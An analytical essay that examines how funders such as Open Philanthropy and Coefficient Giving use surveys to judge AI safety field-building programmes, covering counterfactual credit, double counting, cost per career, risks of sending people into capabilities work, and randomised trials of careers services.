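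The value of what a person would have done instead should also be subtracted from the value of their AI safety work. One commenter had met dozens of people who felt pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. A reply mentioned two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risks, but two successes don't show how often people leave a job they were good at for one that suits them worse. Open Philanthropy's weights were guesses at the value of a whole career and did not subtract the value of the career a person gave up.

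The funder can estimate value more easily when the outcome is money. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) describes a different fund, which supports organisations that raise donations for charities. Ten of them moved about $14 million in 2025, and the fund estimates its average return at about five times its spending, after adjusting for the quality of the charities and for money that would have reached them anyway. Coefficient Giving has no such figure for careers. It lists "How much should we value different types of career shifts?" among its open questions, and is unsure whether it is drawn too much towards results that are easier to evaluate.

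### When three programmes claim the same career

Adding up the estimates for each programme can mislead a funder even if every estimate is correct. Suppose Lena reads a book about AI risk, joins a student group, goes on to a fellowship and gets a research job. Each step might have been necessary, because she joined the group to discuss the book and heard of the fellowship from the group. Or she might have been so interested that any one of the steps would have led her to the job.

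| | All three were necessary | Any one would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Careers lost if one of the three had not existed | 1 | 0 |
| Careers lost if none of them had existed | 1 | 1 |
| Total if each claims its own counterfactual effect | 3 | 0 |
| Total if they split the credit equally | 1 | 1 |
| What Lena tells a survey | All three mattered | All three mattered |

Suppose Lena, a survey respondent, names three programmes that brought her into the field. If all three were necessary, each can truthfully say that she would not be in the field without it, and a funder who adds up their reports will count three careers. Splitting the credit fixes the total by giving each programme a third of a career. But each programme would get the same third if Lena would still have entered the field with any one of them missing. Closing one programme would lose the field a researcher in the first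 case and none in the second. Lena's answer is the same in both cases, so the funder can't tell from the survey which one applies.

Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, shows how this can lead to overspending. Four organisations each spend $500 on reaching the same donor, who gives $1,000. Each reports that it raised two dollars for every dollar it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Joey wanted organisations to publish their methods and agree on a common one, and outsiders to check the results.

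A commenter objected that the four reports may all be correct, since each is about what would have happened without that one organisation, but that it is a mistake to add them up. Another commenter gave an example of how a donor should think instead. GiveWell spends $6 on research, another charity spends $6 on promoting it, and the public gives $10 that it would not have given without both. Paying $6 for the promotion is a good deal if GiveWell will do the research anyway, but a donor who has to pay for both spends $12 to raise $10.

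Coefficient Giving may have paid for most of the steps on someone's path into the field, because Bergal's team there funds university groups, 80,000 Hours, the organisers of EA Global, BlueDot and MATS. It therefore needs to know what the whole path costs for each additional career, and then what would happen if it stopped paying for one part. A respondent who named three grantees counts once in Bergal's headline figure of 60% but three times across the rows of her table, so the rows can't be added up to show how many careers the team's grants produced.

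Programmes are rarely wholly necessary for a career change. A commenter from 80,000 Hours wrote under Joey's post that if one organisation had not existed, a similar one would probably have appeared, and the person might have done something else useful anyway. 80,000 Hours therefore rarely claimed more than 30% of the effect of a career change, and usually assumed it had brought the change forward by six months to four years. If three organisations each claimed 30%, the total would be under 100%, but with five it would be 150%.

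80,000 Hours is less cautious in its recent guide to field-building. It credits BlueDot's courses with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of the seven staff. It concedes in a footnote that the volunteers and others who lead the discussions deserve some of that credit. The student groups and fellowships that many of the participants also went through presumably deserve some too, and each could produce a similar estimate that includes the same careers.

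Surveys would be more useful if they asked when respondents would have entered the field without the programme. Someone like Hazell could answer that, at least roughly, and a funder could add up the years by which the programme brought people's entry forward. One of Joey's commenters had used a similar question to evaluate organisations that campaign for new policies. The commenter first asked them how much credit they deserved, but couldn't see what answers like 40% meant. Asking when the policy would have changed if they had done nothing worked better.

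### Open Philanthropy's doubts about 80,000 Hours

Open Philanthropy knew about these problems before it ran either survey. In 2017 it gave 80,000 Hours $1,125,000 based on 80,000 Hours' own count of changes in people's career plans. Each change scored 1 if it was about as valuable as one person's pledge to Giving What We Can, 10 if it was much more valuable and 0.1 if much less. By the end of November 2016 the total was about 1,500, and 80,000 Hours said it had spent about £472 per point.

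Open Philanthropy (2017) thought some of the documents behind these claims were "salesy" and gave 80,000 Hours more credit than was reasonable. The documents didn't separate the ways 80,000 Hours influenced people, and many of its biggest successes seemed to have come from personal networking, which would be hard to expand. Open Philanthropy also thought the documents understated the role of the rest of the effective altruism community, which would probably have brought about some of the changes a little later anyway.

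Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, was fairly confident that at least half of the points were meaningful. If exactly half were, each meaningful one cost £944. If half of those changes would have happened anyway, each additional one cost nearly £1,900. Open Philanthropy did not publish such a calculation, but it expected the work to be cost-effective, so its doubts affected its estimate of the benefit more than its decision.

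Its judgement rested on several years of following 80,000 Hours, spot checks of the documents and conversations with the chief executive. It also recorded forecasts, including a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 points in 2017. Because this forecast was about the number of points claimed, a more generous way of counting would have made it come true.

The surveys are better evidence than the success stories an organisation collects about itself. Those stories come from people who are grateful to the organisation, and it has no reason to ask who else helped them. Open Philanthropy asked all its respondents the same question, and those who mentioned 80,000 Hours could also mention the friend who had sent them there. Open Philanthropy used the 2020 survey to check the size of organisations' claims about their own influence, though it had its own reasons to hope that its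 grants had worked.

### Reach and cost

University groups had the most mentions in Bergal's 2023 table, with 82, while MATS, which was then just starting, had six. These counts alone don't show that university groups are the better investment. The table below uses both counts, but every other figure in it is invented.

| | A network of student groups | A small fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who named it | 82 | 6 |
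| People reached | 10,000 | 60 |
| Cost | $10 million | $300,000 |
| Mentions per 1,000 people reached | 8 | 100 |
| Cost per mention | $122,000 | $50,000 |

On these assumptions, the fellowship gets more than twice as many mentions per dollar as the network, though it has less than a tenth as many in total. The network would do better if it cost less than $4.1 million, which is quite possible for clubs that students run in their spare time. Neither cost per mention is the cost of producing a career, because the survey reached only part of the field, but comparing them is fair if the survey was equally likely to reach people from both programmes.

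The fellowship's cost per mention is uncertain because it is based on only six mentions. By chance, there could easily have been three or ten, which would have made the cost $100,000 or $30,000 per mention.

The order can also change once you account for what people would have done without each programme. Fellows have usually decided to work on AI safety before they apply. Suppose that only 10% of those who credited the fellowship would be missing from the field without it, compared with 50% of those who credited the student groups. The fellowship would then cost $500,000 for each career it adds, and the student groups would cost $244,000. A funder choosing between them needs to know both the cost and the counterfactual effect, and the surveys measure neither.

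A funder also has to decide how to spend its next dollar, which may achieve much less than the average dollar did. This is clearest with writing. Bergal thinks a few books and blogs have had an enormous influence but most writers will reach hardly anyone, whereas programmes and events can do a lot of good without being exceptional. So the fact that 37 respondents named Yudkowsky's writing is a poor reason to fund another essayist. The survey can't show how many essayists failed, because respondents wouldn't list blogs they had never read.

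### The 40-fold spread

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 results, the 40-fold gap between the best and worst of the 34 listed influences was in total effect, not effect per dollar.

Dividing the scores by cost could shrink or widen the 40-fold gap between the top and bottom influences. If the top influence had cost 80 times as much as the bottom one, the bottom one would have done twice as much per dollar. If the top influence had been a set of essays that cost a tenth as much as the bottom one, the gap per dollar would have been 400-fold. Open Philanthropy had good reason to drop the idea that a few efforts had more than 100 times the total effect of the rest, at least among the items on its list, but it didn't have evidence against a 100-fold difference in value for money.

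The list also had few projects that spent a grant without changing anyone's plans, and a funder would save the most money by avoiding those. It hid differences within its entries too, since it counted all local and university groups as one item although a few of them got most of the credit. Comparing "groups" with "FHI", for example, is of little use to a grantmaker deciding whether to fund the group at a particular university.

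### From the results to a recommendation

Bergal uses the surveys to argue that some kinds of programme are easy to run and "reliably influence people's career trajectories in substantial ways". She concludes that more people should run them.

The evidence for "substantial" is fairly good. Memory and sampling errors could have inflated the 60% who named something her team was funding, but they would have to be very large for the true figure to be close to zero.

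To know whether a programme works "reliably", we need to know how often it works, and that requires knowing about the people for whom it didn't. A retreat that changes the plans of one guest in five is reliable by most standards and one that changes the plans of one in 500 is not, but the guests who changed their plans would give the same survey answers in both cases. Bergal may have better evidence from the grantees' own records, but she doesn't present it. The same few kinds of influence recur in hundreds of answers, which suggests that people's paths are not purely random, but this might also be because almost everyone in a small field passes through the same few places.

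Her conclusion also depends on what the people who might run these programmes are doing now. Bergal thinks that many people who narrowly clear the hiring bar at organisations such as Apollo, Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams could start or help lead a field-building organisation, and would do more good that way. She says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, so she relies on her intuition and that of people she trusts.

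Bergal asked some of them for comments. Two who work at Coefficient Giving agree with her. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, also agrees, but stresses that researchers should spend more of their own time on field-building. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, doesn't know how many of the new hires could found an organisation, but thinks those who can should seriously consider it. He is very unsure whether it is better to do research, as Redwood does, or to train researchers, as MATS does, and he says that anyone who would have advised against working at MATS early on turned out to be wrong. His view is useful because he runs one of the organisations that would lose staff, but none of these opinions comes from the surveys.

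80,000 Hours makes a similar argument in its guide, but the guide takes its main figure from the 2023 survey and quotes Bergal's recommendation, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The conclusion may still be right, and 80,000 Hours has also heard from leaders across the field, independently of the survey, that good field-builders are hard to hire.

Rose made a much more modest claim in 2021, describing the 2020 results as "inputs into our models about what is having an impact" and not a replacement for them. This is a better guide to using the surveys. If a grantmaker already thinks a programme is good because its graduates are impressive and its costs are low, a strong survey result should make them somewhat more confident. A survey result alone is too weak to justify making or ending a grant.

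### People who go to work at AI companies

The survey results don't account for one kind of harm, that field-building may lead people into jobs that make AI more capable and so leave less time to make it safe. This concern dominated the 2026 discussion of Bergal's post on LessWrong, where a commenter asked how far it happens. An engineer who joins a reading group on AI safety and then goes to work on more powerful models might truthfully tell a survey that the group was very good for their career. In 2020, OpenAI's employees had high weights, which raised the score of anything they credited, but a critic who thinks their work does harm would count the same numbers as negative.

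Others replied with figures from MATS. In an early study of its former fellows, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities. That is about 35 people employed in safety for each one in capabilities. A commenter from MATS gave a newer ratio of 8 to 1. Either more alumni have moved into capabilities work since, or MATS now counts them differently.

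Whether a ratio of 8 to 1 is good depends on how the harm done by one capabilities researcher compares with the good done by one safety researcher. If they are equal, every nine alumni do as much net good as seven safety researchers. If the harm is eight times as large, the programme has no net benefit, and if it is larger still, the programme does net harm. The MATS commenter thinks that one typical safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, because so many people already work on capabilities that one more makes little difference. Another commenter doubted that all the safety jobs do good, since making today's models more reliable may only help companies deploy them faster.

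In a broader version of the objection, one commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people to care about AI risk, and that if you count them, field-building has probably done much more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, found this plausible but not obvious. He argued that if you blame field-building for the companies, you also have to credit it with a community that has been publicly worried about AI for a long time and that people now turn to for ideas about what to do.

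Bergal agreed with Habryka's reply. She doubts that the companies sped AI up enough that the world would have gained much useful time without them, and she thinks it would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She also argues that so much money and talent now go into AI for other reasons that future programmes can add very little to its speed. This is her strongest point, because a funder is deciding about future grants. The historical argument depends on how AI would have developed without the three companies, and neither side offers a way to find out.

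Habryka also thinks that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening. On this view, the 60% combines good and bad field-building that should never be added together. Coefficient Giving could partly address this by reporting what respondents at AI companies credited separately from what other respondents credited.

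The seven mentions of the FTX Foundation in 2023 illustrate the problem, since each counts as much in the table as any other mention. Bergal still thinks the good outweighs the harm, but gives the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the FTX exchange, as an example of the substantial harm that has come out of groups worried about global catastrophes. The people who lost money when the exchange collapsed were not in the survey, and no respondent would have thought to weigh their losses against a grant that had started a career.

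80,000 Hours also lists ways field-building can backfire. An adviser might steer someone away from more useful work, or give a bad impression to the people the field most needs, since very capable people often have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks such harm is much rarer than success, because people usually notice when advice doesn't suit them and seldom give up on AI safety after one bad experience. But it admits that people who never got involved are hard to survey, so this is a guess made without data on them.

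### Uses the data can support

A funder can use the surveys to notice influences it had overlooked. Rose argues that something which meaningfully affected just five respondents is worth knowing about, because advisers expected each respondent to do a lot of good. A funder doesn't need an estimate of cost or counterfactual effect to decide that such an influence deserves a closer look. In 2020, for example, the advice and introductions of a handful of individuals mattered as much as whole organisations. Such a person may have no programme or budget, so a grantmaker who reads only applications would never hear of them. A funder who learned of them through the surveys could email to ask what it would take for them to spend twice as long advising and introducing people.

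The surveys can also rule out extreme claims. If an organisation told funders that it was responsible for most of the people in the field, the 2020 results would count heavily against that claim, since no influence got more than 10% of the points. The results also make it hard to believe that deliberate efforts play no part in people's careers. But they can't settle more moderate disagreements, such as whether 80,000 Hours deserves 5% or 15% of the credit for the field.

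Perhaps the best use of these surveys is to choose which programmes to test. University groups ranked first when people answered from memory, they are cheap, and nobody knows how many of their members would have entered the field anyway. They are therefore a better subject for an experiment than a programme that few respondents mentioned or one whose effect is already clear.

An experiment of this kind is feasible. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, ran two randomised trials, one of hour-long advice calls (134 applicants) and one of a nine-week online course (321 applicants). In each, it offered the service to a randomly chosen half of the applicants, told the rest it had no place for them, and surveyed everyone six months later.

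People offered a call were more likely than the control group to report changes, and the share who had found a new role in which they thought they could help animals was about ten percentage points higher. The course seemed to do slightly less for each person, but it took only about 30% as much staff time per applicant, so Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that it was slightly better value. A survey of people already working for animals could have shown how many credited each service, but it could not have provided this comparison.

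The results were still uncertain. More people in the control group than in the treated groups failed to answer the follow-up survey, so the groups being compared were no longer alike. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data, it found effects of a similar size, but none were statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked people's jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on who replies, and found the results promising. But it checked within 13 months of their applying, which was probably too soon for most changes of plan to have led to new jobs.

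The trial of calls was also too small. If 20% of applicants to a careers service would enter AI safety without it and 30% would with it, a trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial of calls had fewer than 70. If a student club raised the chance from 2% to 4%, a trial would need more than 1,100 people in each group. A single club could not recruit that many, but a funder that supports clubs at many universities could. It could randomly choose which of the next universities on its list get a paid organiser this year and which wait until the year after, then look up everyone's jobs a few years later.
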